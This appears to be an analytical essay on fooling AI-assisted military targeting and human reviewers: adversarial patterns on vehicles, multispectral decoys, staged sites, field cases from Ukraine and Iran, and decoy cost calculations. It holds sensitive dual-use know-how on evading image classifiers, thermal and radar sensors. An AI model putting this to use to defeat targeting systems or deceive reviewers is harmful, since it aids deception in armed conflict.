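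*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalyzed the results and found that the second figure meant much less than it seemed to. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant who matched the classifier just twice counted as better than chance. On average, people matched it about 10% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on more than half of the pictures.

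The critics also tested how much the choice of wrong answers affected the results. For example, the classifier had labeled an image of a bright orange curve "volcano", so they offered people that label alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can also contain an orange curve. People chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were similar like these, barely above the 25% expected by chance. This is good evidence that people were mostly matching colors and shapes to the best available label, and that the original paper overstated the agreement between people and the classifier.

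Labels matter in targeting because a Maven user sees the software's label next to the object. Zhou and Firestone observed that some odd images start to "make sense" once the viewer knows what the classifier called them. A reviewer who sees the label could therefore understand the software's mistake, or could talk themselves into agreeing with it. In the same paper, Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can resemble a dog without anyone taking it for one. A reviewer who keeps this distinction in mind can see why a pattern on a van's roof resembles a launcher and still reject the target.

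### Patterns on real objects

Faint alterations rarely work outside a computer, because a small rotation or change of size usually restores the right label. An attack on a real object therefore generally needs a sticker, texture or paint that a camera can pick up. Zhou and Firestone conjecture that if a visible pattern fools many classifiers from many angles, and those classifiers are about as accurate as people, the pattern will also tend to look to people like the thing it imitates.

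If they are right, the patterns most useful in the field would also be the most likely to fool both people and classifiers. The evidence so far is thin. Their test used computer renderings of objects such as turtles and oranges, with surface textures that made a classifier mislabel them from several angles. According to the reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues, people chose the classifier's label over a random one 59.6% of the time, less than ten points above chance.

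Researchers who design inconspicuous patterns usually test whether people notice anything odd. For *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean images with copies that contained a small altered patch. They identified the patched copy 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an older kind of patch. The new patch also didn't stand out on the heat map that shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, so a reviewer who checked the map might not find it either. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) disguised alterations to traffic signs as natural damage and had 32 people rate how realistic the signs looked. Stronger alterations fooled classifiers more often but also made the picture less similar to one of a clean sign.

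Other tests of whether people notice altered images gave mixed results. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) attacked AI models that interpret both pictures and text. Participants who knew that some images had been altered flagged 42% of the altered ones at the higher strength tested and 27.4% at the lower. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of images from attacks that don't limit how much each pixel may change. People easily told these images from authentic ones, although the inventors of some of the attacks had called the changes imperceptible.

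If a patch makes a classifier call a truck a bus, the reviewer may overlook the patch completely and still see a truck. The deceiver still benefits, because the reviewer will probably blame the wrong label on an ordinary software error, and the engineers will have no reason to look for an attack. An inconspicuous pattern would also fix the main weakness of the zebra stripes when the aim is to hide. If the software misses the truck, a person glancing at the raw video sees nothing unusual that would prompt a closer look.

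*The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (Chen, 2022) mentions a 2019 project involving the US Army Research Laboratory. Researchers put stickers on military vehicles, and common detection software could no longer identify the vehicles accurately in urban and forest settings. Chen also used the wargame *Command: Modern Operations* to simulate an air attack on an airfield. With patterns on the airfield, detecting the target took 358 seconds instead of 1, and the mission took 31 minutes instead of 6 and failed, with four aircraft lost.

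These numbers are weak evidence of how real patterns would perform. Chen represented the pattern by lowering a recognition setting from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the simulation shows what would happen if a pattern worked that well. It also leaves out any analyst who might look at the reconnaissance picture and recognize an airfield, which is among the easier things to identify from above.

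These experiments differ greatly from watching a moving vehicle. Participants saw a single still picture, often in the middle of the screen. A truck turns, collects mud and passes under trees while the drone's camera changes its distance and angle, so one misleading frame may come just before several accurate ones. A pattern designed for visible light also may not change the truck's infrared or radar signature, so a reviewer who checks those feeds could still see an ordinary truck.

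Reviewers could also be easier or harder to fool than the participants were. Most participants were members of the public choosing between familiar categories, and they usually had to pick one of the answers given. An analyst knows military equipment better and can ask for another picture before deciding. But telling a launcher from a heavy truck under a tarpaulin is much harder than telling a dog from a crab, and the experiments with cats and omelets suggest that alterations have the most influence when the picture itself doesn't settle the answer.

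### How little research includes people

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on AI should be studied together with the people who use it. To measure how often researchers do this, they started with security researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to early 2025. A search for 15 keywords reduced these to 5,719. They then used software to compare the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics, and checked the results manually. Only nine papers dealt meaningfully with any of the topics. Four concerned trust in AI, three ethics and society, and two human perception. None concerned the effect on people's decisions or systems with a human in the loop.

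The count of nine is almost certainly too low. It includes no perception papers from 2023, when Veerabadran and colleagues and Gaziv and colleagues both published theirs. It also leaves out small human tests inside technical papers, such as the patch test with 28 people. Even 90 would be only about 1% of the list. In *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, McCoppin and colleagues (2023) likewise called the role of human analysis "relatively unexplored" and warned that attackers can also manipulate the maps meant to explain a classifier's decision to an analyst.

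The shortage matters most for how people and software influence each other. Fan and colleagues point out that most experiments treat the person and the classifier as two separate viewers of the same image. In a real system, the person sees the classifier's answer first and remembers how often it has been right. In their own test, which used simulated people, a few well-timed attacks could do more damage than frequent ones, because frequent errors make users stop relying on the software.

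None of the main experiments on human vision measured how often people approve a proposed target when they see the software's label on it and can approve it, reject it or ask for another picture. Until someone tests this with real reviewers, any estimate of how often they wrongly approve altered images is a guess.

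## Physical decoys that look real to several sensors

The experiments with cats and omelets altered pictures, whereas a dummy missile launcher alters the scene in front of the camera. The classifier and the reviewer have both learned that a long tube above a row of wheels usually means a launcher. A good dummy has these features, so they both misidentify it even though they are working as intended. Engineers have no flaw to repair, and a classifier hardened against altered images will be just as confident that the dummy is a launcher.

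Telling real launchers from dummies requires evidence that only the real ones produce. Suppose an area contains two dummies for every real launcher. If the dummies look exactly like launchers to a camera, each object in a daylight picture has a one in three chance of being real, however sharp the picture or good the classifier. If a second sensor responds to every real launcher but only one dummy in ten, an object it detects has a five in six chance of being real. Deceivers therefore try to build multispectral decoys, which imitate a target's signature in more than one band, such as visible light, heat and radar.

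*Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable aircraft, tanks, air-defense systems and rocket launchers, mostly from China. The trade-data platform Import Genius noticed that the customs code for these items indicated plastic sheeting rather than steel. According to Brüggmann, the dummies imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar, though the customs records don't show how well they work.

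### Light, heat and radar

An ordinary camera records the brightness and color of the sunlight a scene reflects. Its pictures show outline, proportions, texture and shadow, and their resolution determines how much of this a dummy has to get right. If each pixel of a satellite picture covers 30 centimeters of ground, a 12-meter truck is 40 pixels long, which is enough to show its proportions but not its hinges, cables or weld seams. A low-flying drone shows far more detail, and dummies tend to be smoother and simpler than real vehicles. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organization of European army commanders, lists texture, shadow and irregular geometry as the usual visual giveaways and expects image-recognition software to get better at finding them.

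Shadows are a useful check because their length depends on height. On level ground, a launcher 3 meters tall casts a 3-meter shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, and a shadow more than 8 meters long when the sun is at 20 degrees. A full-size inflatable passes this check at any hour, but a shadow painted on a flat decoy is right for only one position of the sun.

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so it also works at night. The total amount follows

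*M* = *εσT*⁴,

where *T* is the absolute temperature, *σ* is a constant, and *ε*, the emissivity, is a number between 0 and 1 for how readily the surface radiates. Two surfaces at the same temperature can therefore look different. A surface at 27°C with an emissivity of 0.85 gives off about as much as one at 19°C with an emissivity of 0.95, although reflections from the surroundings usually shrink the difference on the screen. In principle, then, paint alone can put a shape on the ground that a thermal camera picks up, without any source of heat.

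A working vehicle is harder to imitate because its heat is uneven and changes over time. Its engine and exhaust are hot, its air intakes are cool, and its wheels or tracks warm up as it drives. After sunset, a forty-ton steel vehicle cools slowly, while a thin fabric decoy soon reaches air temperature. A decoy that passes in one thermal image may therefore fail in a series taken over an evening. Robitaille notes that decoys often don't give off heat that is consistent or changeable enough to deceive advanced sensors.

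Radar sends out microwaves and measures the echo. Synthetic aperture radar makes images by combining echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite, and it works in darkness and through cloud. The echo depends on an object's material, geometry and internal structure. A flat metal plate reflects the beam away unless it faces the antenna, while an inside corner sends it straight back, so a tank appears as a cluster of bright points rather than a tank-shaped outline. Plastic sheeting lets most of the microwaves through, so an inflatable tank that convinces the eye can look very different from a real tank on radar.

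Radars that measure little more than the strength and movement of an echo are easier to deceive than imaging radars. Russian decoy drones carry a lens that sends back a strong echo. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, writes that this makes them look enough like armed Shahed drones for defenders to treat them as a threat. (Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post and now runs a company that develops decoys.) To deceive a satellite's imaging radar, a dummy has to produce the right pattern of bright points in the image, and the pattern has to change correctly when the satellite returns at another angle.

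In June 2026, Denmark's armed forces and the satellite company ICEYE tested decoys and concealment against radar satellites. Some of the decoys were metal and designed to imitate the radar echo of real equipment. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* attributes success in spotting decoys to good images, repeated passes from different angles, and recognition software able to interpret fine differences. It gives no figures for how many decoys the analysts or the software caught, and ICEYE sells all three. The tests gave the Danes data for improving their concealment and ICEYE data for refining its classifier. Maurin expects a false signature to work best on first exposure, because a system trained on confirmed examples will recognize it.

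Checking several bands helps the reviewer detect decoys. A dummy that passes as real in each of three bands 80% of the time passes in all three only about 51% of the time, if its failures in different bands are independent. But the reviewer may not have images in all three. Cloud can block the camera, and the next radar satellite may come overhead hours after the launcher could have driven away. Hyperspectral cameras, which record hundreds of narrow bands, can help identify a surface's material, but Robitaille describes them as experimental and too expensive to put on many drones.

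### Staging the surroundings

A reviewer also looks at what surrounds the object. Heavy vehicles leave tracks, crews walk about, fuel trucks come and go, and a headquarters uses its radios. The position has to make sense too. Robitaille says that poor placement often undermines decoys made of good materials, and mentions inflatable bridges that Serbian forces put in 1999 where there were no roads. A dummy under thick trees is easier to believe but harder to find than one in the middle of an open field. Another rule, from an article in War on the Rocks, an American defense website, is to imitate valuable equipment that seldom moves, such as headquarters or air-defense batteries. A dummy's stillness will then look less suspicious.

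Olzak (1978) tested how surroundings affect people's search for tanks. Participants searched oblique aerial photographs of real terrain into which the experimenter had inserted one, three or nine tanks, with some groups in convoy. People did better when there were more tanks, and how much better depended on how close the tanks were to a major road. None of the tanks was a decoy, so the experiment shows only that context influences what people find. A deceiver can exploit this by putting several decoys together in a likely place.

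A convincing decoy site has to present its evidence in the order the enemy will collect it. Dolan (2025), in *Like Moths to a False Flame*, gives the example of a command post. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, where Dolan trains intelligence staff, the unit that plays the enemy first picks up radio emissions, then sends a drone to confirm the location, and then fires artillery. A false command post therefore needs radio traffic to attract attention, and vehicles, tents, antennas and generator heat for the drone to detect. The drone stays only long enough to confirm the location because its operators have other sites to check, and they already expect to see a command post. Dolan says the idea has not been tried in an exercise and reports no results.

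Staging of this kind undermines sensor fusion, because a second cue adds little unless it is independent of the first. Software or staff may well treat a radio intercept and a drone picture as independent evidence because they come from different sensors. But if one deceiver arranged both, the picture doesn't help distinguish the staged site from a real one. Using different sensors therefore protects less against an enemy who has planned for all of them than against a fault in any one.

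Radio alone can provoke a reaction. In January 2025, near Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, Maurin pretended over the radio to be in a trench whose ownership was uncertain, and called for help. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check the trench, along with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner. The call had fooled people, or at least worried them enough to look, but Maurin describes the effect of deception on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result."

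A staged site's main weakness is that watching it over time can expose it. A working headquarters needs food, fuel and changes of shift, and its vehicles leave fresh tracks after rain. An analyst who can watch for three days will notice if nobody arrives, but a reviewer with only one recent picture and a matching radio report cannot.

### Mannequins, a launcher and painted aircraft

In early November 2026, footage appeared of mannequins in military gear at improvised roadside positions in Russian-occupied Ukraine. They imitated the mobile fire teams that Russia posts along supply routes to shoot down drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) credits the footage to the Telegram channel Exilenova+, while DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) attributes the pictures to a pro-war Russian channel.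 Ukrainian drones had been attacking real fire teams since at least May, which gave Russia good reason to use decoys.

The footage shows that the mannequins exist, but their purpose is an inference. Analysts at Exilenova+ called them "likely" an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets on their own, but a human pilot could also mistake a small figure beside a road for a soldier. The mannequins may also be meant to make pilots avoid the road. No published footage shows a drone attacking one, and nobody has reported a classifier's output for one. Militarnyi describes the mannequins' clothing but mentions no source of heat. Without one, a mannequin would appear much cooler than a living soldier on a thermal camera on a cold night.

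A month later, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published drone video of a different kind of deception, a dummy of Russia's Kozerog mobile launcher. According to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, the brigade says that Russian troops place such dummies in view near real, much better-hidden weapons. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the gun or launcher that fired, and the dummy is meant to be the first thing they find.

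The shot is real, so the operators are right that there is a weapon nearby, and the dummy only has to mislead them about its location. People often stop searching once they have found a plausible answer. Radiologists, who can miss a second tumor after finding the first, call this satisfaction of search. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, described another case in which Russian troops camouflaged a damaged tank to look like the one that had been firing, and hid the working tank in a separate shelter. A damaged tank is still a real tank, with the shape and much of the radar return of a working one. A classifier that labeled it "tank" would be correct, and the mistake would be concluding that it was the tank that had fired.

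Both deceptions were aimed at human operators, and Defense Express does not mention a classifier. The brigade recognized the ones it described, but that is little evidence of how often the method works, because a unit that destroys a dummy and never finds out will report a destroyed launcher.

The Iranian case is the least clear. On about the sixth day of the 2026 war, ProPakistani's *Iran Reportedly Use Decoys of F-14 Fighter Jets to Trick US-Israel Airstrikes* relayed claims that Iran had painted outlines of F-14 fighters on the ground with thermal paint and moved its real jets into underground shelters. The United States had reportedly released images of weapons hitting decoys. Nearly every sentence in the article includes the word "reportedly", and it identifies none of the experts it cites.

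Israel's military published a video of what it described as a strike on an Iranian Mi-17, a Russian-made transport helicopter. Analysts on X argued that the target could have been an anamorphic painting on the asphalt, a picture distorted to look three-dimensional from a certain angle. The video shows that Israel struck something that looked like a helicopter. If the analysts are right, at least one person was probably fooled, since the military published the strike as a success. The target could also have been a derelict helicopter, which would pass a visual check even more easily than a painting. Neither side has published evidence that settles the dispute, and it is unknown whether a classifier helped choose the target.

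More pictures could have tested the painting theory before the strike. A painting looks right only from near the intended viewpoint, so a drone circling the spot would see the "helicopter" stretch and flatten. Its painted shadow would also stay put as the sun moved. Radar would detect little besides the pavement. One still picture, or a short video from a distant aircraft approaching in a straight line, might reveal none of this.

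In July, Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, made the broader claim that American strike footage showed attacks on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys (*Empty crates, decoys and desperation*, 2026). It took this as proof that the United States had run out of real targets, a conclusion in which it has an obvious interest. Even if some of the objects were dummies, the crews may have suspected as much and attacked them anyway.

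### How often observers are fooled

None of these cases gives a rate. The most relevant field trial dates from spring 1993, when the US Army tested multispectral dummies of its M1 tank and M2 infantry fighting vehicle at Fort Hunter Liggett in California. Observers viewed an array of dummies through standard visual and infrared sights from various distances, by day and by night, and gave 50 to 100 valid responses for each combination of distance, sensor and lighting. In a second part, a platoon of M1 tanks defended itself against a larger attacking force in mock battles, with and without dummies.

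BRTRC's *Deception Algorithm* (1994), a contractor's report on the data, says that a "large fraction" of the recorded engagements were against decoys or false targets, regardless of how well the crews could tell real targets from decoys. (False targets here are chance objects that crews mistook for vehicles.) The actual identification rates are in a classified annex. The public report does, however, explain how crews could end up shooting at dummies they had not accepted as real. It allows three judgments about an object, "real", "decoy" and "unknown", each with its own chance of drawing fire. For a dummy that the crew has detected, the chance of a shot is

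*P*(real) × *P*(fire | real) + *P*(decoy) × *P*(fire | decoy) + *P*(unknown) × *P*(fire | unknown).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews judge a dummy to be real 50% of the time, a decoy 20% and unknown 30%, and fire in 80%, 10% and 40% of those cases. The chance of a shot is 0.40 + 0.02 + 0.12, or 54%, and about a quarter of the shots come from crews who did not believe the dummy was real. A targeting reviewer's rate of false approval, *h*, can likewise include approvals by reviewers who did not believe the target was real. That share should be smaller for reviewers than for tank crews, because an unidentified launcher on a screen is not an immediate threat to the reviewer, who may also have time to ask for another picture.

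BRTRC also estimated how much the dummies would improve the loss exchange ratio, which is the number of enemy vehicles destroyed for each one lost. The improvement was 20% to 50% in combat modeling and 40% in the report's simulation of daytime fighting, which would turn a ratio of 3 to 1 into 4.2 to 1. The simulation came within about 5% of the mock battles, but this is weaker evidence than an independent test would be, because the model's probabilities came from those same battles. Some of those probabilities were also based on very few engagements, and the data on attacking infantry vehicles were too sparse to use.

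Other evidence for this type of dummy is even weaker. Robitaille mentions a 1987 NATO exercise in which one misled a helicopter pilot at only 200 meters, but this was a single incident. Robitaille also quotes an American field manual on studies from the 1980s and 1990s, which found that camouflage, concealment and decoys "greatly reduced correct target attacks", and cites a Chinese military claim that decoys can raise survivability by up to 40%. Neither the studies' finding, as quoted, nor the Chinese figure shows how often a trained person mistook a dummy for the real thing.

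Controlled experiments have better numbers, but they used real or simulated vehicles instead of purpose-built decoys. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998), ten operators searched 1,560 simulated radar images for a mobile missile launcher. Each image contained up to four cargo vehicles as distractions. The cargo vehicles did not make operators miss more launchers or raise more false alarms, but decisions took longer when there were two or three of them. The researchers suspected that the cargo vehicle's radar return was too different from the launcher's to cause errors. A deceiver who relies on visual resemblance alone may therefore slow a radar analyst down without causing a mistake.

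Thermal images gave worse results. See and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by O'Kane and others in which 18 tank gunners viewed thermal images of 15 American and Russian military vehicles. When the gunners named a specific vehicle, they were right 55% of the time. The experimenters had ranked each pair by how many visible features separated them, such as wheels instead of tracks or the presence of a gun. A quarter of the mistakes were between vehicles one step apart, and fewer than 5% were between those nine steps apart. If trained gunners confuse real vehicles this often, a dummy needs only the few large features that people use to tell vehicles apart.

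Automated sensors have failed at a similar task in space. In 1997 and 1998, the American missile-defense program flew an interceptor past a mock warhead and decoys without trying to hit anything. The sensor could not distinguish some of the objects from the warhead, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019). Later intercept tests used decoys that did not look like the warhead and were easy to tell from it. The physics of objects in space differs from that of trucks in a wood, and modern classifiers are much better. But the choice of decoys matters in any such test, since a system tested only against poor decoys will score well even if realistic ones would fool it.

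The evidence lacks a trial in which a current classifier and trained reviewers judge the same dummies and the same real vehicles. The real vehicles are necessary because suspicious reviewers may also reject real targets. BRTRC lists the enemy dismissing real targets as decoys among the benefits of using dummies. For example, with ten real launchers and twenty good dummies, and again with invented rates, trusting reviewers might approve strikes on 95% of the launchers and 70% of the dummies. On average, they would waste 14 strikes and let 0.5 launchers escape. After a warning about dummies, they might approve strikes on only 75% of the launchers and 40% of the dummies, which would waste 8 strikes but let 2.5 launchers escape.

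## What it costs to fool both the machine and the reviewer

An army that wants dummies has to choose between buying better ones and buying more. Companies that sell multispectral decoys argue that their products are cheap because the missiles they attract cost so much more. Testing that claim means counting everything a decoy gains and costs. Over the time it stands in the field, its return is

*R* = *p* × *W* + *S* − (*D* + *C* + *U*),

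where *p* is the chance that the enemy strikes it, *W* the cost of the weapon spent, *S* the value of the real equipment it spares, *D* its price, *C* the cost of its crew and *U* its upkeep. If software and a reviewer choose the targets, *p* is *m* × *h*, the chance that the classifier flags the decoy and the reviewer then approves it.

In an invented example, each strike uses a $100,000 weapon, and the classifier flags each of two decoys 80% of the time. The first decoy costs $2,000, and reviewers approve a strike on it 20% of the time when it is flagged. The enemy therefore strikes it 16% of the time, losing $16,000 on average. The second costs $20,000, and reviewers approve a strike 70% of the time when it is flagged, so the enemy strikes it 56% of the time and loses $56,000 on average. After subtracting the decoy's price, the second gains $36,000 and the first $14,000. But the first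 costs the enemy $8 for each dollar spent on it, compared with $2.80 for the second.

An army short of money should buy the cheap kind, since $20,000 pays for ten, which together draw $160,000 of fire. An army with only one hilltop where a launcher would look plausible should put the better decoy there. Ten decoys also need ten times as much carrying, guarding and repair as one. In this example, once crew and upkeep cost more than about $5,200 per decoy, the better one also draws more fire per dollar.

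A decoy that the enemy doesn't strike this week can stand for another. If the odds of a strike stayed the same each week, the cheap decoy would draw a missile after about six weeks and the better one after about two. The extra $18,000 would then mostly pay for drawing the missile sooner, which matters when time is short. In practice, the odds fall once the enemy has identified a decoy.

The value of spared equipment is the hardest part to estimate. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024), someone who makes decoys for the Ukrainian army says that each dummy Patriot air-defense system destroyed means a real one was spared, but that is true only if the same missile would otherwise have hit a real one. Even a small chance of this can outweigh everything else. If one in twenty of the weapons that hit dummy howitzers would otherwise have destroyed a real $3 million gun, each hit on a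 dummy saves $150,000 on average, more than the weapon cost.

### Wood, pipe and plastic

Mykhailo Roman, a volunteer in western Ukraine, makes some of the cheapest decoys, which are dummies of the Stugna anti-tank missile launcher built from metal, wood and plastic drainpipe. The first ones cost $78 to $104 each, and later ones cost about $26. His group had sent up to 200 to the front by March 2024.

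Dummies of the M777 howitzer cost more but attract more expensive weapons. BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* reports that Reaktyvna Poshta, another volunteer group, makes them from plywood for $500 to $600. Russia often attacks them with Lancet exploding drones, which cost about $35,000 each. Pavlo Narozhny of Reaktyvna Poshta claims that one dummy, repaired with tape and screws, has survived at least 14 Lancets in more than a year at the front. If so, it has used up about $490,000 worth of drones, but a single example chosen by the maker is weak evidence of the average. An anonymous Ukrainian company told RBC-Ukraine that its M777 dummies, made from old sewer pipes, cost less than $1,000.

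These prices may leave out much of the labor, some of which volunteers provide free. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that workers at the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest need about two weeks to make a dummy M777 and as few as four days to make a dummy D-20, a Soviet-designed howitzer. Roman's first D-20 took two months. Two weeks of one person's work at $20 an hour would add $1,600, about three times what the plywood gun costs.

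In visible light, a decoy made from cheap materials for a few hundred dollars may fool a person as well as a classifier. After Ukrainian troops left Avdiivka in early 2024, pro-war Russian channels reported that soldiers had carried off a dummy Sentinel radar, and that it was hard to recognize as a dummy even on the ground. A Ukrainian officer told the BBC that a visiting commander saw dummy M777s and asked who had ordered artillery there.

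It is much less clear whether decoys that imitate heat and radar signatures are now just as cheap. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) reports that The Telegraph found inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers for sale on Chinese and Russian online marketplaces, with some of the aircraft priced at a few hundred dollars. One Chinese manufacturer, Gauss, advertises models that imitate thermal and radio-frequency signatures. The low prices and the advertised signatures may belong to different products, so they don't establish that a multispectral decoy costs a few hundred dollars.

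The import figures are a poor guide to spending on decoys because they cover everything imported under one customs code, including sports equipment and swimming pools. 24 Канал's *120 мільйонів на надувні літаки й танки* (2026) puts these Russian imports from China at $120 million or more since February 2022, which appears to be the same total as the €110 million that Brüggmann reported. At $300 each, $120 million would buy 400,000 dummy aircraft, so much of the money presumably went on civilian goods or more expensive decoys. The Telegraph says earlier evidence had confirmed that Russia used at least some Chinese decoys. According to 24 Канал, the Chinese factories offered much lower prices and faster production than Rusbal, the Russian company that used to supply the defense ministry.

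The best price information for Western multispectral decoys comes from Inflatech, a Czech company. VOA reported in March 2023 that Inflatech's decoys cost $10,000 to $100,000, have a thermal footprint and show up on radar. Two to four soldiers can carry one and inflate it within ten minutes. The inflatable part of the company's dummy HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, weighs 43 kilograms, not counting the compressor and heat generator that the crew also has to carry and run.

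Judging by Inflatech's own figures, its decoys seem to be much less detailed on some sensors than on others. Fiorenza (2023) reports that the company gives a dummy Leopard 2A4 tank a "granularity" of 0.2 meters in visible light, 0.6 meters in heat and 4 meters in what it calls the electronic band. If granularity means the smallest detail the decoy reproduces, and "electronic" includes radar, the dummy could produce a tank-sized echo but not the pattern of bright points that a real tank would show on a good imaging radar.

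The table shows how much the enemy's weapon must cost for each decoy to pay for itself, using the two strike rates from the invented example. It leaves out the cost of crews and upkeep, and the value of the real equipment that the decoys save.

| Decoy | Reported price | Weapon cost needed at a 16% strike rate | At a 56% strike rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stugna launcher, wood and pipe | $26–104 | $160–650 | $50–190 |
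| M777 howitzer, plywood or pipe | $500–1,000 | $3,100–6,300 | $900–1,800 |
| Cheapest Chinese inflatable aircraft | a few hundred dollars (taken as $300) | $1,900 | $540 |
| Inflatech multispectral inflatable | $10,000–100,000 | $62,500–625,000 | $18,000–180,000 |

Any of the first three decoys costs far less than the $35,000 Lancet the enemy would waste on it. An Inflatech decoy is worth its price against a Lancet only if it is near the bottom of the price range and the enemy is fooled often. Against a $500 drone, even the plywood gun would have to spare real equipment or survive several hits to be worth its price.

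Inflatech's chief executive, Vojtech Fresser, argued in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Inflatable Tanks* that the owner of a decoy wins economically if the enemy destroys it with something four times as expensive, and said the real ratio could be 20. This ignores the decoys that the enemy never strikes. At four to one, the owner breaks even if the enemy strikes one decoy in four, and loses money if it strikes only 16% of them. Inflatech also says that soldiers can set up and fold a decoy at least 50 times, according to Soldier of Fortune. That would bring a $100,000 price down to $2,000 per use, unless the enemy destroys the decoy sooner.

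A decoy costs far less than the weapon used against it when that weapon is an expensive missile. In August 2024, Russian forces lost track of a real M270 rocket launcher in Ukraine's Sumy region and reportedly fired an Iskander-M ballistic missile, worth about $3 million, at an inflatable one a few kilometers away. The missile would have cost at least 30 times as much as the decoy, even at Inflatech's highest price. According to Army Recognition, the drone footage apparently showed an inflatable rail above the cab, so the observers had evidence of the deception and missed it. Kyiv Post credits a single Czech blogger with identifying the decoy.

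Russia fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at wooden dummy HIMARS launchers in the first week of their use, according to a 2022 Washington Post report cited by Ukrainska Pravda. Estimates of a Kalibr's cost range from $1 million to $6.5 million, so ten would have cost between $10 million and $65 million. Against that enemy, a multispectral decoy would have needed to perform much better than a wooden one to justify its extra cost.

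### Paint and patches compared with ordinary deception

A deceiver could also spend the money on a pattern designed to mislead the classifier. In 2022, RAND, an American research organization that advises the Pentagon, examined whether this was practical in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues. The team imagined an American force searching for a valuable enemy object with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications, while software combined the results and people checked each detection. They studied only attempts to hide the object and left decoys for future work, so their findings don't show how patterns compare with dummies at attracting fire.

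Hiding was easy on a computer. The team trained a small classifier that labeled 73% of ordinary pictures correctly. An attacker who could alter every pixel and knew everything about the classifier cut its accuracy to 8%, and one who had neither its design nor its training pictures still cut it to 18%.

Digital versions of the patterns had reduced detection almost to zero on three different detection models. The team then printed the patterns, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone in the high desert. The printed patterns disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer capture them clearly. The researchers estimated that a pattern might have to be as large as a football field to work against a distant surveillance aircraft, which is too large to put on a truck.

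A vehicle is also harder to hide from video than from a single image. If errors in different frames were independent, a pattern that hid the vehicle in 99% of frames would still let a camera recording 30 frames a second detect it about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. But neighboring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

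The clearest comparison with ordinary deception came from recorded speech, where software identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. A sophisticated adversarial attack lowered this to 70%, while adding plain static lowered it to 56%. Reducing the sampling rate by 10%, a change the researchers say people can't hear, lowered it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software, but the crude methods were also far easier to use.

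In radar images, simulated metal reflectors placed on vehicles reduced the software's detection score from 57 to 32, but retraining brought it back to 56. The reflectors also made bright spots that would attract a reviewer's attention. Transmitters that add false information to the radar picture could be more effective, because they might fool people as well as software. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an enemy able to do this would have no operational reason to use a signal that fools only the software.

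They judged that attacks designed to hide objects were less dangerous to the American military than academic research implied, and that other ways to hide were often cheaper, more practical and more effective. That was reasonable for high-flying aircraft whose detections people check. Since then, drones in the war in Ukraine have begun to carry recognition software right up to their targets, where a camera can see a pattern clearly. Some can reportedly finish an attack alone. A pattern that works only in the last 100 feet might now be enough to save a truck, though nobody yet knows whether the stripes on Russian trucks work that well.

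The researchers also expected any attack to stop working soon after it was discovered, since engineers can retrain the software on examples of it and distribute an update within hours. They suggest that decoys can also supply training examples, though this helps only if the sensors record some difference between the decoy and the real thing.

### How good a decoy has to be

Two American air-defense officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, argue at West Point's Modern War Institute that medium-quality decoys are usually good enough. They cite Ukraine's dummy Patriots, made from painted wood, metal and broken equipment. Jamming and air defenses have pushed both sides toward cheap, expendable reconnaissance drones that send back low-resolution video, so a dummy only has to look right from the drones' altitude. Even if an analyst later notices a wooden missile in the strike footage,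 the real battery will have had time to fire or move.

A decoy can also be simpler when the real equipment does less that needs imitating. Ukrainian Patriot crews are trained to strictly limit their radar transmissions, so a dummy that transmits nothing is less suspicious than it would be if real batteries transmitted regularly. This saves the Ukrainians the expense of imitating a signal.

Alexander and Burlison's evidence of success is suggestive. By May 2025, Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year they claimed as many as five more, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. Some of those strikes may well have hit dummies, but we can't tell from the claims how many did, because officials also exaggerate and real batteries can survive an attack.

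On the opposing view, each added sensor and each additional look makes a convincing decoy much more expensive. According to a French defense journal summarized by Ukrainska Pravda, a modern dummy should match the real equipment's appearance, heat, radar return, electromagnetic emissions and sound, and should simulate an explosion and fire when hit. It should also need as few people as possible, because they work beside something meant to attract missiles. Zhang and colleagues likewise expected that an enemy would find it much harder to fool three kinds of sensor at once, but they did not estimate the cost.

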